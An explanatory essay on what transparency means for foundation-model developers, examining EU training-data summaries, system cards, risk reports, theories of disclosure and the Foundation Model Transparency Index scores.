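# Is Releasing Information About Foundation Models Enough to Count as Transparency?

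## What do developers release about foundation models, and to whom?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. GPT, Claude and Gemini are families of such models. Their developers publish technical documents, answer regulators' questions and let some outside researchers see internal material. This may not amount to transparency, because a company can publish a document that doesn't tell readers what they wanted to know.

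The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train each model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the official form. In the field on crawlers, the programs that copy pages from the web, the Commission asks for the domain names from which the developer took the most content, the top 10% by size, written in the style of "example.com". Developers can provide a long list as a downloadable file. In OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), that field holds one sentence, which lists kinds of site (academic and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and regional portals) but no domain names.

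Suppose someone runs a large gardening forum and wants to know whether OpenAI trained the model on its posts. The owner can learn that OpenAI's crawler is called GPTBot, that OpenAI collected pages from about March 2013 to May 2026, and that the training text ran to more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). But the owner can't tell whether the forum is among the community sites OpenAI mentions. OpenAI also mentions Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated versions, but doesn't say which version. If it did, the owner could look for the forum in that version.

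The Commission's wording gives OpenAI some excuse. Its covering notice describes the list as being in "summarised narrative form", although the form itself tells developers to list names. Even a full answer would have left out the smaller 90% of domains, for which the Commission only recommends that developers reply to owners who ask. Still, "example.com" is hard to read as a request for kinds of site. Other developers gave similar answers. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, found no developer that had named the specific websites it crawled.

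### What there is to know

The developer is the organisation that builds a foundation model and holds the information about it. EU law calls the developer a "provider" and the foundation model a "general-purpose AI model". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reserves "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models, which are subject to most of the safety rules.

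Building a foundation model takes immense amounts of data and computation, but adapting one takes far less. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that, as a result, a few companies build the models that thousands of other companies and millions of consumers use. Those few companies therefore hold most of the information anyone might want about the models.

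Information about a foundation model covers three stages. The first is building the model, including the data, labour and computing used. The second is the model itself, including its design, capabilities and risks, and what the developer has done to address those risks. The third is use, meaning who uses the model, for what, under which rules and with what effects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 100 questions about these stages, with 34 on building, 30 on the model and 36 on use. Some are quite specific, such as how the developer pays the people who write training examples, where those people live, and how much water the final training run consumed. The index also covers whether any test questions appeared in the training data, which would inflate the scores, and what the five largest government contracts for the model are.

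A developer knows more about a model's training data and test results than about how people use it, because it chose the data and ran the tests but can observe use only where it runs the service itself. Once others have downloaded a model and run it on their own machines, the developer sees little of what they do with it.

### How the information leaves the developer

Release, in the broad sense, covers any route by which information leaves the developer, whoever receives it and in whatever form.

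A system card is a document in which a developer describes one model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards; a shorter version is called a model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers a typical range of subjects: weapons, hacking, child safety, election integrity and the model's behaviour when it works on a computer by itself. It also reports some results that are unfavourable to Anthropic. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

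System cards can change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and, according to the card's change log, revised the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) six days later. Among other changes, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its tests, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

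On launch day OpenAI also published a much shorter page about the same model, *Safety overview* (2026). It first reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. "Critical" is a term from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This is a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will evaluate and manage serious risks from its models in general. A system card reports the results for one model, and its verdicts are hard to interpret without the framework.

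Risk reports are a newer form than system cards. A system card covers one model, while a risk report makes a case about the danger from a developer's models taken together, including some it has not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, the possibility that models act against their developer's intentions. That section rests on eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and has its own list of limitations. Anthropic redacted parts of the report before publishing it.

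A training data summary describes the data used to train a model but doesn't include the data itself. By December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tracker, had recorded 80 of these summaries. It also listed another 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the researchers could find none.

Developers often give regulatory filings only to a public authority. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) note in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that developers meet most of their duties under the AI Act through confidential documents. The training data summary is one of the public exceptions. Regulators can also request more information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three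 weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Business customers can request documentation about a model from OpenAI through a form linked on its *EU AI Act* help page.

Under researcher access, a developer shows selected outsiders material that it keeps from everyone else. Anthropic gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, a private version of its risk report and extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models was low. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

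The terms of such access vary. In the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted. A few weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had much less access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and saw only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing.

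Finally, a developer can release the model itself. A model has open weights when anyone can download its weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, and run it. Outsiders can then test a great deal, but they may still not know how the developer made the model. Wan and colleagues found three of the most influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, relatively opaque. Fewer companies release the training data as well. Of the ten developers in the 2023 edition of the index, Bommasani and colleagues counted two that released both weights and data, Hugging Face and Stability AI.

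Some disclosures exist only because someone outside the company asked for them. Stanford CRFM (2025), which hosts the index, lists seven companies that submitted transparency reports on their main models for the 2025 edition. The index team had to compile reports for the other six itself.

### Three audiences

Regulators, researchers and the public want different things from all this.

A regulator needs to know more than test scores to decide whether to step in, which the AI Office can do by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety claims rest on choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels developers to disclose these as choices. A regulator might then ask why the developer stopped testing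 a model when it did.

Researchers want to know whether others can reproduce a result, such as whether an outside team running the same safety test on the same model would get the same score. To find out, the team needs the code, the exact prompts and access to the model. Wan and colleagues report that companies evaluate their main models extensively but often give too little detail for anyone else to repeat the evaluations.

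Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) draws on more than 150 documents to measure what 13 organisations disclose about the effects of their models. The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but it does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Partnership on AI adds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private recipients, so the public does not see it.

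"The public" also includes people with quite different needs. The European Commission expects training data summaries to serve copyright holders, people whose personal data a developer may have collected, companies that build products on the model, academic researchers and consumers. The same document can help some of them but not others. In the Astra summary, OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, which is of some use to a researcher who studies how developers train new models on the output of older ones, but the summary gives the forum owner nothing to act on.

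### Practices and explanations

"Transparency" in AI can also mean explainability (also known as interpretability), which involves tracing how a model got from its input to its output. The two meanings are easily confused. Suppose a bank uses a foundation model to screen loan applications and the model recommends turning someone down. An applicant who asks why the model made that recommendation is asking about explainability. Questions about what data the developer used, whether it tested the model for bias and what the tests found are about the developer's practices.

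A developer could answer every question about its practices and still not know why its model rejected a particular applicant, since it is hard to see how a large neural network reaches any given result. Researchers who download a model's weights may also be able to explain some of its outputs even if the developer doesn't disclose the training data. Bommasani and colleagues measure practices rather than explainability, by looking at the information developers share. Whether releasing information is enough for transparency is also a question about practices.

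### Five conditions

People who call a developer transparent may have any of several conditions in mind, and a disclosure can meet one and fail the next.

- Public availability: anyone may lawfully obtain the information without special permission.
- Discoverability: a member of the intended audience can find it with reasonable effort.
- Direct statement: the developer asserts the fact itself, so that readers need not infer it from hints or scattered figures.
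- Meaningful disclosure: the information is specific and intelligible enough for its audience to answer the question, or make the decision, that it is meant to serve.
- Verifiability: someone other than the developer can test whether the disclosure is true and complete.

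## What does the word "transparency" require?

People use "transparency" to mean anything from public availability alone to a set of several conditions, including that others can understand and verify the information. In the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Bommasani and colleagues describe it as the property of being visible and easily understood. This requires more than public availability, since a public document can be hard to follow. They add that when an organisation discloses information transparently, other people can obtain, share, read and verify it. Their index measures only what companies share, so a company could score well without meeting this description.

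Most scholars who have tried to define "transparency" had governments in mind. According to *Targeted Transparency* (2022), a law review article, "disclosure" typically refers to rules that make private organisations release information they would otherwise withhold, so that consumers and investors can choose well. Some scholars use "transparency" and "disclosure" interchangeably. For those who distinguish between them, the EU's training data summary requirement is a disclosure rule, and following it does not necessarily make a developer transparent.

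### Transparency as release

On the simplest account, an organisation is transparent once it has released the information. Sturges (2007), an information scientist, describes transparency as the absence of concealment. Cruz Romero (2023), in *Defining Transparency*, quotes the political scientist David Stasavage, who defines it as the "public release by bureaucrats of information that they use to make decisions". Cruz Romero also quotes a review by Cucciniello and co-authors, which defines it as the extent to which outsiders get access to information about how public organisations work. A developer that shows its test results only to a regulator isn't transparent under Stasavage's definition, which requires public release, but it is transparent to some extent under the review's definition, because a regulator is an outsider.

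Neither definition requires anyone to read the information, let alone understand it. There is a good case for not requiring more, though this standard may seem too easy to meet.

One advantage of release is that an authority can check it. An official can see whether a list of domain names is on a website and fine the developer if it isn't. To find out whether forum owners understand the list, the official would have to survey them, and the developer could dispute the survey.

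Usefulness is also hard to require, because it varies from reader to reader. Cruz Romero rejects definitions that call for "useful" information for this reason, and adds that skilled people can often recover facts from awkward formats or by comparing sources. A file of 50,000 domain names would be useless to most people, but a forum owner could search it for their own domain.

A developer that has to be helpful also gets to decide what would help. Michener gives an example in *OpenGov Conversations* that shows why this is dangerous, although he himself wants more than release. In the Dominican Republic and Panama, political parties report their finances to an electoral tribunal, which checks the reports and gives the public only a summary. The summary is presumably easier to read than the full accounts, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the parties are manipulating the figures or whether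 the tribunal is doing its job.

It also seems unfair to hold developers responsible for who reads their documents or what those readers already believe, because developers can't control either. If a developer posts a clear warning and a customer never opens the page, it would be odd to call the developer secretive.

The release account can also explain more failures than its critics tend to admit. Its defenders can fault OpenAI's Astra summary without a theory of communication, because OpenAI never released the domain names. Many complaints about uninformative documents are probably like this one, in that the writing is clear enough but the developer has left the information out.

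The account is much less useful when a fact is public but buried. Wagner (2020), in *Incomprehensibility and the Law*, warns that a speaker who wants to confuse people can obey a disclosure rule by putting the required text inside a longer, deliberately complicated one. Wagner would therefore make speakers legally responsible for making sure their target audience can reasonably understand the key message. A speaker who couldn't show this would bear the consequences of the misunderstanding.

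Wagner's rule differs sharply from the release account, but the word "reasonably" addresses much of the worry about fairness. A developer would be responsible for a page that a typical pharmacist or forum owner couldn't follow, but not for a customer who never opened it. The harder problem is that someone must first name the target audience, and foundation models have many. A regulator might have to pick one audience for each item of information, which is slower than telling developers to publish a list.

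### Visible information and accurate conclusions

Michener and Bersch, in *Identifying transparency* (2013), complain that scholars had written a great deal about transparency without settling what counts as transparency. They think this leaves the word open to abuse, since a government can attach it to almost any policy. They propose two conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Information has to be visible, and people have to be able to draw accurate conclusions from it, which they call "inferability".

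Visible information is complete and findable. Michener explains that a process that left no record is not visible, even if people conducted it openly. Inferability depends largely on the audience, and Michener lists things that increase it: third-party verification, simplifying devices such as charts, figures broken down into their parts, and machine-readable files.

Breaking figures down can matter a lot for AI models. Suppose a developer accurately reports that its model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, but the model refuses 99% of them in English and 60% in Swahili. A Swahili speaker who relies on the overall figure will greatly overestimate how often the model refuses dangerous requests in Swahili.

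If both conditions are necessary, strength in one can't make up for a failure in the other. Michener makes a similar complaint about a well-known rating of freedom of information laws. The rating takes off only 2 points out of 150 when a law makes citizens justify their requests, although he thinks such a rule calls the whole law into question. He would list such failures separately, as things a law must never do, so that good marks elsewhere can't hide them.

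Michener treats verification as something that improves inferability. Michener and Bersch's definition doesn't make it a separate condition, so in principle a developer can be transparent even if nobody has checked its statements. But the definition requires readers' conclusions to be accurate, and they won't be if the developer's figures are false. Outsiders therefore need some way to check the figures before they can know that a developer meets the definition, especially if the developer has a motive to mislead.

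Completeness is also a problem because no developer could publish everything about a model. Information can only be complete with respect to some question, such as which websites the developer crawled. Findability and inferability also come in degrees, so someone has to decide how much is enough.

### How more information can hide a fact

Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016), in *Managing Opacity*, also start from visibility, but they divide it differently and don't think it is enough for transparency. For information to be visible, it has to be available, which here means only that someone has recorded and stored it, perhaps in secret. Its owner has to approve its release, whether because of a law, an industry custom or a belief that it is right. Outsiders also have to know that the information exists, where to look and how to make sense of it, and getting it can't take too much effort.

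The recording stage is easy to overlook. If the minutes of a meeting list the people present but omit that the organisers kept someone out, releasing the minutes later won't reveal this. Similarly, a developer can't disclose the result of a safety test if nobody recorded it.

Stohl and colleagues illustrate the problem of access with the library of the London School of Economics. In the early 1970s it had three separate catalogues, one of which listed books in the order they had arrived. Anyone could consult it, but to find a book, a reader had to go through the titles one by one.

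Stohl and colleagues consider an organisation transparent when outsiders can clearly follow the activities and decisions that led to an outcome. They propose that making more information visible can reduce transparency, contrary to the usual assumption that it increases it.

This can happen by accident, when an organisation publishes so much that readers miss the important items or feel swamped and stop paying attention altogether. It can also be deliberate, when an organisation subject to disclosure rules publishes so much trivial material that readers never reach what it wants to conceal. A subtler method is to brief selected audiences first, with a favourable framing, which makes them less likely to study the full information when it comes out because they think they already know it. A short launch-day post about a new model could have this effect on people who might otherwise have read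 the system card, whatever its writers intended.

Stohl and colleagues argue for this reversal from examples and earlier research on information overload, but they don't measure it. The paradox also depends partly on what one counts. By their own account, information becomes less accessible as it takes more effort to get. If a developer buries one bad test result among 500 harmless ones, the total amount of visible information goes up, but the bad result becomes harder to find and so less visible. That result's visibility and the developer's transparency fall together, which isn't paradoxical. Their argument is still a reason not to judge transparency by the number of pages.

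The volume of released information may matter less than it did in 2016, because a reader can now ask a language model to search 500 files in a few minutes. This helps people who know what they are looking for, but a pharmacist who doesn't know that the developer tested its model on children's doses won't ask about it.

### Transparency as communication

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, one of the BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) observes that British institutions were publishing more than ever while people reported trusting them less. By itself, this is weak evidence against transparency. O'Neill doubts that trust had really fallen, because people who tell pollsters they distrust hospitals still want their operations.

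O'Neill's better argument is that transparency gets rid of secrecy but not deception. People can deceive in public, and some will do so more if they know that everyone can read what they write. For example, a head teacher whose references may become public writes bland ones. O'Neill also thinks that a flood of information only confuses people unless someone they already trust sorts and assesses it. To have good reason to trust a claim, people need to be able to trace it to a source and run some checks on that source. Finding the same claim in several newspapers doesn't help, because they may have copied it from one another.

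O'Neill compares this to informed consent. A patient who agrees to an operation needs information they can check and assess, and a large amount of material they can't test is no substitute. She admits this is demanding. Most patients rely on someone else's judgement, so they have to trust that person before they can assess anything.

O'Neill nevertheless keeps the narrow meaning of the word. In *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* (2006), she holds that transparency works well against secrecy but demands too little for effective communication. If a developer published an unreadable file, she could call the developer transparent and say that transparency isn't enough. Michener and Bersch could agree with her about everything a reader needs, but they wouldn't call the developer transparent, at least to readers who can't make sense of the file.

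O'Neill's later book, *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication*, is partly about anonymous material online, which makes it harder for readers to assess which claims are true. System cards mostly avoid this problem because readers know which company published them, but it is still difficult for readers to check what the company wrote.

Legal scholar Mark Fenster argues that the idea of transparency rests on too simple a theory of communication, in which the state sends out information, the public receives it, and government becomes more democratic and accountable. He thinks this theory misdescribes the state, the information and the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transparency Fix* (2017), a review of his book, gives some of the reasons. Official documents record only part of how officials made a decision. They may mislead readers if only some are released, or overwhelm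 them if a great many are. The public is also often distracted or indifferent.

This is a problem for the release account, which assumes that the information already exists inside an organisation and only has to be released. Developers decide which tests to run, which results to write up and how to describe them, so two honest teams could produce quite different system cards for the same model. Fenster also doubts that states can control information well enough to keep secrets, so his criticism isn't only that governments hide too much.

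The central point of *Transparency* (Flyverbom, 2016) is that whenever organisations disclose something, they choose what to show and to whom, and so direct attention away from other things. Flyverbom's example is Google's Transparency Reports, which record how governments ask the company to remove information or block the internet. The reports contain important facts, but they focus on governments, and Flyverbom thinks this can distract readers from the part that Google and other internet companies play. Google began to speak about the limits of the reports only after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance.

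Flyverbom also quotes Christensen and Cheney, two scholars of organisational communication, who regard transparency as the result of an audience making sense of what it sees, rather than as a property of a message. Taken literally, this would be a strange standard for developers, because a misleading system card would count as transparent if an expert saw through it, and a clear one could count as opaque if its reader was careless. It seems more sensible to ask what a reasonable member of a named audience could learn from the document.

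### On paper and in practice

David Heald, who writes about public finance, describes this gap in *Varieties of Transparency* (2006) as the difference between nominal and effective transparency, or roughly transparency on paper and transparency in practice. He had already used the distinction in *Fiscal Transparency* (2003), an article on how the British government reports its taxes and spending. Britain was very transparent by international standards, but Heald found a major gap between what the government claimed and what it did. Part of his evidence was that the government often changed its definitions of public expenditure. Even if it published every figure on time, someone comparing two years might be comparing different things.

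A developer could do the same with a safety test by changing the questions between two models and reporting both scores under the same name. Each score would be accurate, but readers would misjudge the progress.

The gap seems to be common. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed eighteen disclosure policies in the United States and elsewhere, including those on company accounts, nutrition labels and school report cards. They found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

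Heald also separates event transparency from process transparency. For a foundation model, publishing test scores in a system card would be event transparency. Explaining how the developer chose the tests and decided to stop testing would be process transparency, and Martino Lena points out that nobody compels developers to disclose these choices.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford go further and question whether transparency can achieve what people expect of it. They object that people sometimes treat seeing a system as the same as knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They ask whether anyone can open a "black box", a system whose workings outsiders can't see, and whether doing so would be enough.

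Open weights are a good test of whether releasing information is enough for transparency, because outsiders can inspect every number in the model. But most people can't tell from those numbers how the model will behave. Someone who tests the model and finds that it gives dangerous medical advice still can't make the developer withdraw it, and withdrawing it wouldn't remove the copies on other people's computers.

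### An invented example

The differences between these accounts are easier to see by following one fact through each stage of an invented case. A company called Fennick builds a model that pharmacists use to check doses. Before launch, its staff ask the model 1,000 questions about medicines for children, and it recommends an unsafe dose in 60 of its answers. They record the results in a file with one row per question. Each row gives the medicine, the child's age, the unit of weight and whether the answer was safe, but not the question itself.

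| What Fennick does | What outsiders can do | Which accounts are now satisfied for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the file to itself | Nothing | None |
| Sends the file to a regulator in confidence | The regulator can ask questions or step in | Access for outsiders, to a limited extent |
| Puts the file online among 300 others, with coded column names | Anyone can download it | Public release; nominal transparency |
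| Links to the file from the model's main page, with a plain title and a key to the codes | Pharmacists can find it, and a data analyst can work out the pattern of errors | Visibility and inferability, for analysts |
| States on the main page that the model gave an unsafe dose in 60 of 1,000 questions | Pharmacists know the overall error rate | "Visible and easily understood" |
| Explains that 58 of the 60 errors came from the 200 questions that gave the child's weight in pounds | Pharmacists can convert the weight to kilograms first | Visibility and inferability, for pharmacists; effective transparency |
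| Publishes the questions and scoring rules, and lets outside laboratories test the same version of the model | A laboratory can repeat the test | O'Neill's conditions for well-placed trust |

A pharmacist can understand Fennick's statement of the error rate perfectly and still get the wrong idea. She would probably assume a 6% risk for every child, but the model failed on 29% of the questions with weights in pounds and on only 0.25% of the others. The index's description and Michener and Bersch's definition lead to different conclusions here because a statement can be easy to understand without leading its readers to an accurate conclusion.

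Suppose instead that Fennick's staff had deleted another 40 unsafe answers before counting. Fennick would fail Michener and Bersch's definition from the start, because nobody could draw accurate conclusions from the file. But everything in the table would look the same from outside until the laboratories could repeat the test, so pharmacists would have no way to know about the failure before then.

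The table leaves out Stohl and colleagues because they have a different requirement, that outsiders be able to follow the decisions that led to an outcome. If Fennick launched the model despite the errors, even the laboratory that repeats the test does not learn who made that decision or why.

Cruz Romero is missing too. He cites the release definitions with approval and rejects the demand for usefulness, but his own definition also requires free media and effective ways of holding officials to account. Fennick couldn't meet that definition by itself, whatever it published.

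O'Neill could call Fennick transparent as soon as the file was online, but would advise pharmacists to withhold trust until someone could check it. Most pharmacists would never run 1,000 questions themselves, so they would have to trust the laboratory. Ananny and Crawford would presumably point out that the pharmacist and the laboratory now know about the problem with pounds but still can't make Fennick fix it.

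### Three questions in one

Some of these disagreements are about what transparency is, others about what makes it good, and others about what it causes. Keeping them separate matters because an argument about one often does not help resolve the others.

Bommasani and colleagues list several criticisms of transparency, most of which concern its effects. Organisations often continue bad practices after disclosing them, unless the public or the government pressures them to stop. Companies may engage in transparency-washing, using disclosure to appear accountable and avoid harder questions, such as those about their power. Disclosure can also harm privacy or reveal commercial secrets. These criticisms could be true under any of the definitions above, and they are reasons to want something besides transparency, or sometimes less of it.

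If a definition of transparency includes its effects, nobody can test whether transparency has those effects. For example, if a developer counts as transparent only when someone can hold it to account, then transparency leads to accountability by definition. Supporters of a failed disclosure law could always reply that it hadn't produced real transparency. Michener avoids this problem. He says that transparency serves little purpose when no journalists are looking for good information, but he treats this as a reason why it may be ineffective rather than a reason to deny that it exists.

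Format and timing affect the quality of a disclosure, but few people would call a developer opaque because its report was late or was scanned rather than machine-readable. Verification is harder to classify. Michener treats it as adding to the quality of transparency, and O'Neill treats it as a condition for trusting what a developer publishes, but neither includes it in the meaning of the word.

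The remaining dispute is whether transparency requires only release, or also requires that an audience be able to find and understand the information. The best arguments for requiring only release were that officials can enforce it and that developers shouldn't have to answer for careless readers. Both are about what the law can fairly require of a developer, and they may well justify a rule that requires only release. But a good argument for limiting a developer's duty doesn't show that its audience can see anything. Once Fennick had put its 300 files online, it might have met every legal requirement, but a pharmacist who looked through them would still not have known that the model made mistakes with pounds.

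## What do transparency scores count?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each developer a score out of 100. The average in the 2025 edition was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Wan and colleagues released that edition in December 2025 and expected the EU's training data summaries to improve the results in 2026. No 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December 2026.

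### One hundred yes-or-no questions

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question worth one point. It comes with a short definition, notes on what a developer has to disclose to earn the point, and an example of a qualifying disclosure. A developer's score is its total number of points, so every question counts equally. For example, publishing the terms of use, which every company in the 2025 edition did, earns as many points as releasing the model's weights.

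A point can mean less than the name of its indicator suggests. The "Crawling" indicator covers the name of the developer's crawler and how website owners can opt out. The owner of the gardening forum could use this information to keep the crawler away in future, but a developer can earn the point without naming any website it has already copied.

Two members of the index team score each company separately, then discuss disagreements until they settle on an answer. In 2025 they made 1,300 pairs of decisions for 13 companies and agreed on 89.4%, compared with about 85% in the two earlier editions. Two people awarding points at random, at the same overall rate, would agree a little over half the time, so the questions seem fairly clear. They may still not be the right questions, because two people can agree that a company has published its terms of use but disagree about whether this makes it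 transparent.

The team then sends each company its scores. In 2025 companies had a week to respond, and many then argued their case in emails and video meetings. The companies checked the final reports before the team published them. Stanford CRFM, which hosts the index, has partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose this and deny that it affected the scores.

### Why the average rose and then fell

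| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who compiled the information | The index team | The developers | Seven developers; the index team for the other six |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Range | 12 to 54 | 33 to 85 | 14 to 95 |

The scores are only partial evidence that the industry opened up in 2024 and closed again in 2025, because the team changed its method both times.

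For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the original questions but asked developers to submit their own reports, where previously the team had searched for public information. Developers included information they had never published. Writer, for example, disclosed how much electricity it had used to train its model. The new information raised the average score by 14.2 points, from about 44. That is about two-thirds of the 21-point rise, and I would count that part as a real gain in transparency.

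The rest is harder to interpret because the two editions covered partly different developers. The average score on the labour behind training data rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more of the companies in the sample didn't use outside workers for that work. The 2024 edition also covered only developers that agreed to submit a report. Cohere and Inflection, which the team had scored in 2023, declined, so they dropped out of the average.

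In 2025 the team resumed scoring some companies that hadn't submitted anything. Those six averaged 25, while the seven that wrote their own reports averaged 54, not far below the 2024 average. The nine developers that appear in both editions fell from an average of about 55 to 49, a drop of 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Most of the questions were also new, some of them stricter than before.

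Seven of those nine developers scored lower in 2025, including Meta, which lost 29 points, and Mistral, which lost 37. But IBM gained 31 and Writer gained 16, which offset much of the decline in the average.

### Developers that stopped disclosing

Comparing what the same developer disclosed about the same subject in both years gives better evidence of regress. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) and the energy use and carbon emissions from training. In 2025 it disclosed none of these. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta gave the type and number of chips it had used in 2024's disclosure, but only the type in 2025's.

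Misuse policy is another example. OpenAI explained in the system card for GPT-4 that it used human reviewers and automated systems to find people who broke its rules, and that it might warn, suspend or ban them. The card for o3, the model that the team scored in 2025, had much less detail about enforcement.

These disclosures mostly concern different models, so the companies may have left the older information public while not publishing the same information for a newer model. Readers who want to know about the current model are still worse off. Wan and colleagues offer these cases as examples and don't count how many there were across the industry, so the cases show that some developers regressed but are a poor guide to how many.

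Companies also became less willing to take part. Bommasani and colleagues report on the index's website that 74% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that declined said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

### Openness or effort?

When companies responded to their first scores in 2025, they clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. This raised their final scores by 9.71 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The average score must have been about 31 before these responses, so almost a quarter of the final average came from companies' exchanges with the scorers.

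Some of the 9.71 points could reflect openness and some could reflect effort. A company that publishes a figure for the first time has become more transparent. One that points out a policy the team overlooked has only corrected a mistake, and one that rewrites an answer to fit the scoring notes may not have disclosed anything new. Wan and colleagues don't report how many points came from each.

Six indicators depend on things that are public by nature, such as a change log or downloadable weights, so the team could check them without the company's help. Companies that wrote their own reports earned 4.6 of these six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. The first group therefore seems to have been somewhat more open already, but this gap is much smaller than the twofold gap in total scores. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from preparing a report, including the new information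 that companies released in it.

It's fine to reward effort if it gets information published. In 2024, large companies told the team that it was hard to get lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to agree on releasing a fact. A company that makes this effort helps its readers. But scores that reward effort are a poor guide to how secretive companies are, since a company may score low because it hides its practices or because it never assigned anybody to write them down.

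### Product documentation and research models

*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023) criticized the index in detail the month it launched. It defines transparency as "openness in good faith", which a checklist cannot easily capture. Lambert wrote the critique with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron. EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, hosts a revised version.

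The critics mainly complained that the index measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. For example, OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built GPT-4, yet the model earned half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, and 48 points overall. The critics thought researchers would have given it zero. They also calculated that releasing the weights and training data was worth only 3 points in 100, even though it lets outsiders check many of a developer's other statements.

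This was a fair criticism in 2023, and the index team has since addressed part of it. A developer could once earn one point for saying what kind of input its model took and another for what kind of output it produced. In 2025 it had to disclose both, along with the model's size, components and architecture, to earn a single point. OpenAI earned no points that year for information about the model itself. Lambert was among the outside reviewers of the new indicators but did not necessarily endorse them.

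Model weights are still worth one point. Whether that is too little depends on the reader. A researcher may need the weights, while a hospital that buys access to a model may care more about how the developer announces changes. The critics were right that counting every indicator equally is a choice about whose needs matter, but so is any other scoring method. Readers who dislike equal scoring can ignore the total and look up the indicators they care about.

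The critics also objected that the team had judged research models as if they were commercial services. For example, BLOOM-Z, a freely downloadable model from a research collaboration called BigScience, lost points because nobody had disclosed how many people it affected or which industries used it. Its makers had no way of knowing this, and monitoring everyone who downloaded the model would have been a serious breach of trust. The critics found more than ten questions that didn't apply to such a model and, after correcting what they saw as mistakes, gave it 85%. They were hardly neutral, since all of them had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, but they were right that the questions about users didn't fit.

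In 2025 the team scored only companies, reasoning that academic and non-profit developers work differently. That removes the unfairness to research projects, but it also excludes some of the developers that have tried hardest to be open, so readers can't use the index to compare companies with them.

Another change lets companies that don't have the information earn a point by saying so and naming whoever does. They can also usually earn one by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. This is fair to a small developer that rents its computers and can't find out how much electricity they used, but it makes a high score harder to interpret. The company Writer earned every point for data on how people use its model, although no company in the index gave detailed statistics on the amount of use. Writer sells to businesses and disclosed that it lacks key information about what they do with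 its models. That disclosure is useful, but someone who saw only the full score would expect Writer to have published the statistics.

### Writing about harm

Lambert and his co-authors also thought the index counted writing about possible harms as transparency. They compared this to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries, which might be a good idea but wouldn't make the company more transparent.

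I think this is right about general warnings but not about test results. If the gun company had measured how often its guns went off when dropped, publishing the results would make it more transparent, because customers couldn't otherwise know what it had found. The index gives points for both, but the points for describing risks are easier to earn. In 2024, 12 of the 14 developers described risks, but only 5 had evaluated their models for unintentional harms such as bias, and only 4 for deliberate misuse.

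The 2025 indicators come closer to measuring what a developer did. One is whether it disclosed which risks it considered while developing the model, and another is whether it tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Nine of the 13 companies earned the first point and four earned the second. Which risks a company considered is at least a fact about that company, so the objection now has much less force.

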